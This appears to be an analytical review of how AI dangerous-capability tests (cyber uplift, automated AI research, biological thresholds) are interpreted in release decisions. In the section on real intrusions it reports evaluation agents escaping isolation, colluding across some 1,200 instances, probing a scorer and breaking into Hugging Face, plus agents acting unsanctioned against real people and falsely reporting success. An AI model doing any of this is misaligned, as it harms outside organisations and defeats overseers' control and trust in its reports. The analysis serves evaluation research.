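All of these results come from models working alone. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker, and few other researchers have tried to measure such help.

The closest thing to an uplift trial dates from 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Meta gave 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security, an hour to attack a practice target using a search engine, then another hour using Llama 3 405B as well. Meta's main paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the uplift as insignificant for both experts and non-experts. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have inflated any gain or tiredness could have hidden it. An hour is also very short for this kind of work, and the model is far behind current ones.

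Other studies address related questions. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 58 people look for fraudulent emails or signs of intrusion, and found that they made fewer errors with a model's help, which is uplift for defenders. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that an AI agent helped novices get started in capture-the-flag contests, but it studies how people learn. In an April 2025 contest against 403 human teams, AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy tasks, about as well as the humans, but fell far behind on tasks with many steps, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The contest had no teams of people using AI, and its finding about long tasks is out of date.

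The lack of trials matters somewhat less here than in biology, because a cyber agent can do the whole task itself. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the work by hand, and on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models often did worse than the models alone. If a cyber agent takes over a network in 12 runs out of 12, a novice who starts it and leaves it alone should get roughly the same result. The score of an agent this independent is therefore close to a minimum for what a person using it could achieve on the same task, and a novice's chance of success without it is presumably near zero.

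The task in the range is only part of an attack. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI on the rest: the attacker would have to deal with the model's safeguards, get into the network, and avoid or outpace anyone responding. A person would also have to choose a target and use what they took. If novices fail at those stages, a model that completes the range task perfectly won't help them much. An experienced criminal group may already be able to carry out those stages, so the model would mostly save it time.

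A randomized trial of uplift in network attacks would be easier to run than Active Site's trial was. Evaluators can copy a cyber range as often as they like, successful attacks are recorded, and participants don't handle anything dangerous. Evaluators could randomly assign novices and professionals to work with or without a model, start them outside the network, and have a security team defend it. They would measure how many participants got in before the team stopped them, and how many hours of their own time it took. The main difficulty would be secrecy, since the trial would teach participants how to attack a network.

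Gekker and colleagues would start even earlier, with the decision that the test is meant to inform. In their worked example, the concern is employees who attack the critical infrastructure where they work. Those people already know the network, so help with surveying it from outside is of little use, and the ability worth testing is moving through it undetected. A range that ignores alerts doesn't test whether the attacker would stay undetected, which is the more important part of that ability, however many steps the range has.

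### What real intrusions add

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude from AI companies' security analyses that criminals and state-associated groups now use AI in real operations. An early example was LameHug, which Ukrainian authorities described in July 2025. This malware used a language model for some of its low-level work. Evaluators at MITRE, a US research organisation, had already built a nearly identical prototype in their laboratory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. This modestly supports their threat model, because attackers later did what the evaluators had imagined. The MITRE team also called the operation "fairly primitive", since people had scripted all of the control.

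In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more autonomous campaign, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model's output also sometimes included false reports of success.

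This shows that the ability worked against real targets. It doesn't show uplift, because a state-backed espionage group can break into organisations without AI, and nobody knows how many of the 30 it would have entered anyway. The group may have gained labour more than skill. The formula for added harm in the opening section assumed that AI doesn't change how many attacks people attempt, which is a poor assumption here. If N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of attempts without and with AI, the added harm is:

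H × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀)

Suppose a group working by hand could attack 10 organisations and get into two of them, a success rate of 20%. With AI, it attacks 30 and gets into three, so break-ins rise by half even though the success rate falls to 10%. A trial that gave each attacker one target and counted successes would show only the lower success rate, making AI look like a hindrance to attackers. A cyber trial should therefore record working time as well as success. Gekker and colleagues similarly list abilities that let an attacker work on a larger scale among those most worth testing.

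Reported incidents are also a biased sample. A company may notice misuse of its own models, but it has no records of attacks that use a downloaded model. Failed attempts are less likely to come to light than successful ones, so nobody can calculate a success rate. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* makes the same point about one-off demonstrations, which can show that something is feasible but not how a typical attempt would go.

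Investigators could supply part of the missing comparison by rebuilding the network from a past intrusion as a range. Professionals would then try to achieve the intruders' objective with their usual tools, and others would try with the model. The result would apply only to one network and one group's goals, but it would give an estimate of p₀ for a real attack.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, with no human attacker involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

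This intrusion is stronger evidence of ability than any result from a cyber range, because the target was a working company with its own defences and nobody had simplified it. It is weak evidence about evasion, because Hugging Face found out within days, and about what an ordinary attacker would gain, because few could run hundreds of agents on a leading company's computers. There would presumably have been no attack that week without the agents, but we can't infer from this whether a team of people could have got in, or how much faster they would have been with AI.

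METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the clearest available demonstration of the ability the test was meant to measure was a by-product of agents trying to get around the test. AISI had a similar but smaller incident while comparing two ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, when agents took what it calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A range score indicates whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. Both incidents concern what agents do without that instruction, which anyone running the next evaluation needs to know, even if a person planning an attack may not.

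## Tests of AI research ability and the measured pace of AI research

AI companies also treat the ability to automate AI research as dangerous. It could cause harm even if nobody misuses it, because models that do most of the work of building their successors could produce new models faster than people can test them or design safeguards for them. Companies therefore test how well each model does research tasks. These tests are a proxy for faster research, which is legal and happens inside the company, so the company can compare scores with the pace of its own work. This should be the easiest case for the representation standard, but researchers have found speed surprisingly hard to measure, even when they can watch people work.

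### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress here is METR's time horizon, which, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes, industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts all cite as evidence of rapid growth. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

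P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls each time t doubles. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success, because the exponent is zero when t equals h.

A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 (an invented figure) would complete 77% of three-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of less than two and a half hours. The 50% level is a convention, and for a user who needs reliability, the horizon overstates the length of task the model can handle.

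Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That same month, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Much of the difference between 12 hours and half an hour probably arises because Bengio and colleagues were describing tasks that agents could complete reliably.

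Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours is easy to misread, because the 16 hours are the time a human would need for the task. The model may finish such a task much sooner or keep working much longer. METR considers 16 hours near the upper end of what its current tasks can measure, so the test is close to saturation.

The time horizon does well by the performance standard because it ranks successive models sensibly and still distinguished them when most older benchmarks no longer could. It doesn't show how much a model speeds up anyone's research. The tasks are self-contained with clear success criteria, and the people METR times are usually new to the particular task, whereas a researcher at an AI company already knows the code and often has to decide what counts as success.

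### Developers with and without AI

In 2025, METR directly tested how AI tools affect developers' working speed. Between February and June, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

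As in the laboratory trial with novices, people gained less than experts had expected from the models' benchmark scores. The measured slowdown is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and their measured speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR regards these results as very weak evidence and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably discouraged others.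 Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each by hand, and AI cuts them to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half, but if the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

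The actual bias was probably smaller. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted in 2026, raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20% by adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to err on the high side. The problem also predates the follow-up. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the 2025 trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks because he feared having to do them without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic as well, at least for that developer.

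Even the timing became unreliable, because developers who use agents often work on something else while the agent runs. METR's options include surveying people and giving everyone the same fixed task, as it did in the pilot that found a 1.8-fold speed-up from one Claude model to another. A METR (2026) survey from May has separate questions about speed and about the value of what people produce. Speed can increase more than value, because someone with AI may finish many more tasks that were barely worth doing.

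### A fifty-fold speed-up on one task

AI companies don't have to recruit volunteers to measure uplift, because their own staff use the models every day. Anthropic's most striking result, though, comes from a test that it repeats for each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would take four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

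The size of the multiple depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote and warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. Models have made only small gains on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible and have already found most of the easy improvements. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026), METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on the human record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained between 1% and 1.5%. People had achieved gains of about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each.

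These were different models from the one that reached 52-fold, but that can explain at most a little of the gap. A company's own training code is probably closer to the speedrun than to Anthropic's test, because its engineers have strong reasons to remove waste. The 52-fold result is good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at this kind of work than Opus 4 was, since both started from the same code, but it is very poor evidence of how much faster Anthropic develops models.

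### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that the company drew on internal records, including Slack.

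The share of work that reached AL4 rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but a share above a cut-off can jump even when the underlying change is modest. If much of the work was already just below AL4 in February, a slightly better model would have moved it past the cut-off. The share also doesn't measure how much time researchers saved, because someone who checks every step of a task that Claude "leads" may finish little sooner than someone who directs Claude closely.

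AI also does some work that people would probably not have done themselves. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on them, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of anyone's time. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

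In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower and mentions METR's research on how people overestimate such gains.

Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to support the opposite kind of claim, arguing in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found this evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on later evidence, including its own evaluations. Staff surveys are weak evidence, whether they are used to show that a model is harmless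 or that it makes people four times as productive.

### Why the overall pace can lag behind

The overall rate of progress is the measure closest to the danger. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that it has found no lasting doubling of its pace of development that it can credit to AI, and that the model remains far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. In July, Anthropic had likewise concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

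This is compatible with a 52-fold speed-up on one task and with Claude leading a quarter of the work. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. People spend five of them writing and fixing code, and the other five waiting for experiments to run, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 52 times faster, the coding takes about half a working day and the whole project goes 1.96 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five weeks, so faster coding alone can at most double the pace.

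Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the time goes to work that AI makes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 52 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.24 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.08 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If the 26% of work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, Anthropic would be moving about 35% faster. This is only an illustration, because the index may not count work by time. Even a fourfold gain on half the work would fall well short of doubling the pace.

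The formula assumes that the steps happen in sequence and the project stays the same. A team that saves time on code may run several projects side by side until it runs out of computing power. Bottlenecks can also move or shrink. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and that it now uses a Claude model to review every proposed change. If AI came to handle work that takes up three-quarters of the time instead of half, the limit on the speedup would rise from twofold to fourfold. A company that is below the twofold criterion today could therefore pass it suddenly.

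Anthropic also has to decide what to count as pace and how much of any change to credit to AI. One candidate is the slope of its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports Anthropic's two estimates of how the slope changed with Mythos Preview. Growth became 1.86 times as fast if the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast if it bends at Opus 4.6, so the choice of starting point determines whether the figure exceeds twofold. The larger figure depends on a jump over only two months, so it can't establish a sustained change. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Opus 5, a later model, sits on the steeper, post-Mythos line.

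Even a lasting change of slope wouldn't show that AI caused it. If, for example, extra computing power and new staff alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast, AI would account for only a 1.33-fold gain out of the 1.86. To separate the two, Anthropic would need to know how fast it would be moving without AI, which is another form of p₀ from the opening section. Anthropic can observe its actual progress every day, but it has no comparison group from which to estimate that speed.

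### Agents on unpublished research questions

Whether AI can clear the remaining bottlenecks depends largely on research judgement, which is hard to test because most tests need a score that a computer can check. Anthropic gave agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one, while two people closed about 23% in around a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

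Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did not use a fixed score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, computing power for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

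The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing almost impossible to understand.

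The logs show where the judgement failed. The agents began with ideas much like those of the original authors, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their model credits. They had AI reviewers, and some of those raised the same objections that the human experts later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. (The AI reviewers may not have recognised quality either. Nearly all their verdicts were negative, and there was no good paper to test them on.)

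Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because blind review at AI conferences is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents' papers also exceeded the page limit, so a conference would have rejected them without review. Rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The result seems sound for mid-2026 models on questions like these, though stronger models have appeared since.

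Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% compares Mythos Preview only with researchers' poor choices.

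How much this weakness limits the pace of AI research depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from people scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If so, a model with no research taste could still do most of the work, and if judgement took only a tenth of the time, automating the rest could speed up research at most tenfold. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. But their experiment also challenges this calculation's assumption that work done faster is still worth having, because their agents did fast, competent engineering in support of conclusions that the experts did not believe.

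### Outside checks on company data

Nearly all of the data on the actual pace of AI research come from AI companies. A company may want investors and recruits to believe that its models speed up research, and regulators to believe that the speedup is still below any dangerous level. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

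As an outside check on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. Tests of this kind mainly help answer the first question, because outsiders can't determine what happened inside the company without its records.

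Mowshowitz complains that models have saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomy and that the company now relies on impressions. More tests would help, but AI research ability is the one dangerous capability for which a company could measure the outcome directly. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could randomly assign some projects to the newest model and others to one from a year earlier, then record how long each project took to produce a result that other researchers later used. Staff would probably object less to an older model than to none, but METR's experience suggests that the evaluators should choose the projects before anyone learns which model each project will get.

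## Release decisions made on disputed evidence

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, before researchers agree on what its test results show. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards while saying only that they could not rule out real-world uplift. Both have also made firmer claims. Anthropic has said that its models fall short of a more serious biological threshold, and OpenAI has said that one of its models has reached the company's highest level of cyber risk.

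### Claude Opus 4 and a rule for doubtful cases

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds. In May 2025, the relevant threshold was a model that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic STEM background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to a press report reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. A model at this threshold needs protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers that block help with such weapons in real time, and more than 100 security controls to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model.

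The policy also covers doubtful cases. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that it must apply the stronger protections if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. It had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. The evidence included the plan-writing trial, with its 2.5-fold uplift, as well as expert red-teaming and a range of automated tests. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the uplift described in the threshold.

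Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put it a little more strongly in the press report. He said someone could try to synthesize a virus like the one that causes COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". This is still much weaker than claiming that the company had shown it was possible.

Under the rule, Anthropic needed proof of safety, so the weaknesses of a trial with eight to ten people per group and a secret rubric made Opus 4 harder to clear. The same trial would have justified very little if Anthropic had needed proof of uplift before acting. In principle, the rule rewards better testing, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further evaluation put Opus 4 below the threshold.

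### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software tools. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution.

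The comparisons with experts were mixed.

| Test | Human result | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | Average 40% | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended questions on fixing laboratory procedures | Median expert 42% | Below the median, but the best of the models tested |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, experts' consensus answers 80% | Between the two |

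The older GPT-4o also beat the average human score on the virology questions, so beating that score cannot explain why OpenAI changed its mind. ChatGPT agent improved most clearly at finding scattered information. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could help users substantially, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They expected a beginner to need practical skill and judgement as well, and warned that the model's mistakes could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work. Because the threshold concerns novices, the experts' assessment supports the High rating less strongly than their general enthusiasm suggests. OpenAI reported no trial with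 novices. Active Site's participants were in the laboratory at the time, but the results came seven months later.

Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI's main argument was that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if no single one looked important. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with its predecessor, but it doesn't show which model crossed the threshold, so the choice of July 2025 was a judgement call. OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording almost exactly for GPT-5 three weeks later. In Fortune (2025), a member of OpenAI's staff said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, while admitting that the company could not be sure the danger was real.

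### Claude Opus 5.5 and two biological thresholds

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it had separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team with the model could do without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

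Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" in the same way. One of these was Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic describes that model's CB-1 status in three different ways in its system card. It states in the summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but writes in the detailed findings that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and in the discussion of the automated tests that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The evidence fits the last two statements better. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on VCT, far above the expert average, and passed Anthropic's mark for notable capability on both of its long virology tasks, but none of these tests involved people with a basic technical background attempting a task.

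Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic relied on the same kind of comparison to assess Claude Opus 5, treating it as passing the thresholds that earlier models had passed and failing those that Mythos had failed. He thought this made sense, and for a release decision it mostly does. But any doubt about one model's result carries over to the next. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. So sixteen months after Opus 4, the company had still not settled whether any of its models gives novices this much help. The answer would be useful to other developers, particularly those deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model, because Anthropic's filters would not protect anyone from a model released that way.

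Anthropic makes a stronger claim about CB-2, that Opus 5.5 does not cross the threshold. Expert red-teamers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. Similar weaknesses had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Biology experts gave that model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4. No expert has yet rated any Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

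These findings are relevant to the threshold in a way that exam scores are not, because a scientist who can't be relied on to read past a paper's abstract is a poor substitute for a leading specialist. But they come from a small number of people, and Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain of its judgement about Mythos 5.1. The company resolves its doubts by assuming that the model has the ability at CB-1 but not at CB-2. In case it is wrong about CB-2, it adds filters, which also restrict some legitimate biology research.

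Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, says the earlier version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic calls the new version a clarification, but it looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but placed it below CB-2. That classification would probably have been harder to defend under the earlier wording.

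Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two smaller models, followed Opus 5.5. Anthropic treats both as CB-1 models and places them below CB-2, largely because more capable models are also below CB-2. For Haiku 5.5, released in October, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests. Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. A model that is less capable overall can therefore be better at a particular skill, which is a reason to keep testing small models directly.

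### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI was also cautious at first in computer security. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above, and that the company had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.

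In 25 days, the company went from being unable to rule out a danger to asserting that it existed. Neither company has asserted a danger in biology with the same confidence. This is probably because a cyber agent can carry out the whole technical task in a test, as Astra later did on AISI's hardened network, while comparable evidence about novices in biology would require weeks of laboratory work.

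The Critical rating did not stop the release. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers two days later and, according to Axios, limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The rating determined who could use which abilities, but OpenAI still had to judge whether those limits would hold.

### What a test result should change

Bayes' rule shows why a company can reasonably act on a test that proves so little. The rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after a test result:

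P(dangerous | result) = P(result | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(result)

Suppose evaluators start with a 10% probability that a new model would give dangerous help. Their test flags 95% of dangerous models, but also 80% of safe ones, because it mostly measures general knowledge. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (100) | 95 | 5 |
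| Safe models (900) | 720 | 180 |
| Probability that a model with this score is dangerous | 11.7% | 2.7% |

A low score cuts the probability that the model is dangerous by almost three-quarters, but a high score barely raises it because a safe model would probably have scored high too. Typical knowledge benchmarks show this pattern.

Sceptics and worried experts can read the same high score and go on disagreeing because it shifts their estimates only slightly. Someone who started with a 1% probability of real-world uplift would move to 1.2%, and someone who started at 50% would move to 54%. Even if more tests of the same kind were independent, a model would need high scores on 13 of them to raise a 10% probability above 50%. Real benchmarks overlap heavily, so a long list of them in a system card may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests.

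A test that resembled the feared task more closely might flag only 60% of dangerous models but just 5% of safe ones. A high score would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 57%, while a low score would reduce it only to 4.5%. This test is better than the first at ruling danger in but worse at ruling it out.

### The cost of being wrong

The probability alone doesn't determine the decision. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and F the cost of putting those safeguards on a safe model. If the safeguards work, adding them is the better choice when:

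p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently M / F > (1 − p) / p

In the first example, the right-hand side of the second form is 7.6 after a high score and 36 after a low one. The test can therefore change the decision only if missing a dangerous model is between 7.6 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad, the company should add safeguards after a high score and leave them out after a low one. If it is five times as bad, safeguards are not worth adding after either score, and if it is a hundred times as bad, they are worth adding even after a low score.

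For a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, many would put the ratio much higher than 36. If it were 1,000, the company could leave out the safeguards only if the probability of danger were below about 0.1%. A test that misses 5% of dangerous models could not lower a 10% starting probability that far. Even if the test never flagged a safe model, a pass would still leave a probability of about 0.6%. On those numbers, Anthropic and OpenAI were right to add safeguards, almost regardless of their biology test results.

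The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevented only half of it, M would have to be twice as large to justify the same decision. The formula also treats F as fixed, the assumption working scientists are most likely to dispute.

### The burden on legitimate science

The great majority of people who ask a model detailed questions about viruses are scientists, students and doctors. A filter that blocks dangerous answers will also block some answers they legitimately need, as Anthropic admitted when it introduced the ASL-3 classifiers. The harm includes delays to vaccines and treatments, which are harder to count than misuse but could also lead to many deaths.

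Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, and ten of them come from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop about 10,000 legitimate questions, a thousand for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the ten answers would have helped the attack, which an uplift trial is supposed to measure.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It still barred dual-use work (research with both beneficial and harmful applications) in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that, in the company's view, most of the original blocks added little safety. It also shows that the burden depends on the precision of the filters as well as on the rating,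 since Anthropic could make F much smaller while still treating a model as dangerous.

Organisations whose research the filters still obstruct can apply for an exception through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This is a sensible way to separate scientists from attackers, but it probably works better for a university or drug company than for a student or a small laboratory in a country where Anthropic has few contacts. The objection is strongest against restrictions that nobody reviews. A precaution adopted because the evidence was uncertain should lapse or shrink if better evidence shows little uplift, but companies have little incentive to pay for that evidence once the safeguards are running.

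### How a reassuring score can fail

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have scored high, and weak elicitation makes a high score less likely. Suppose evaluators run the first test carelessly, with poor prompts and too little compute, so that only 60% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones score high. A low score now reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 8.2%, rather than to 2.7%. Low scores also become more common, so the careless evaluators would clear nearly half of all models, compared with fewer than a fifth before.

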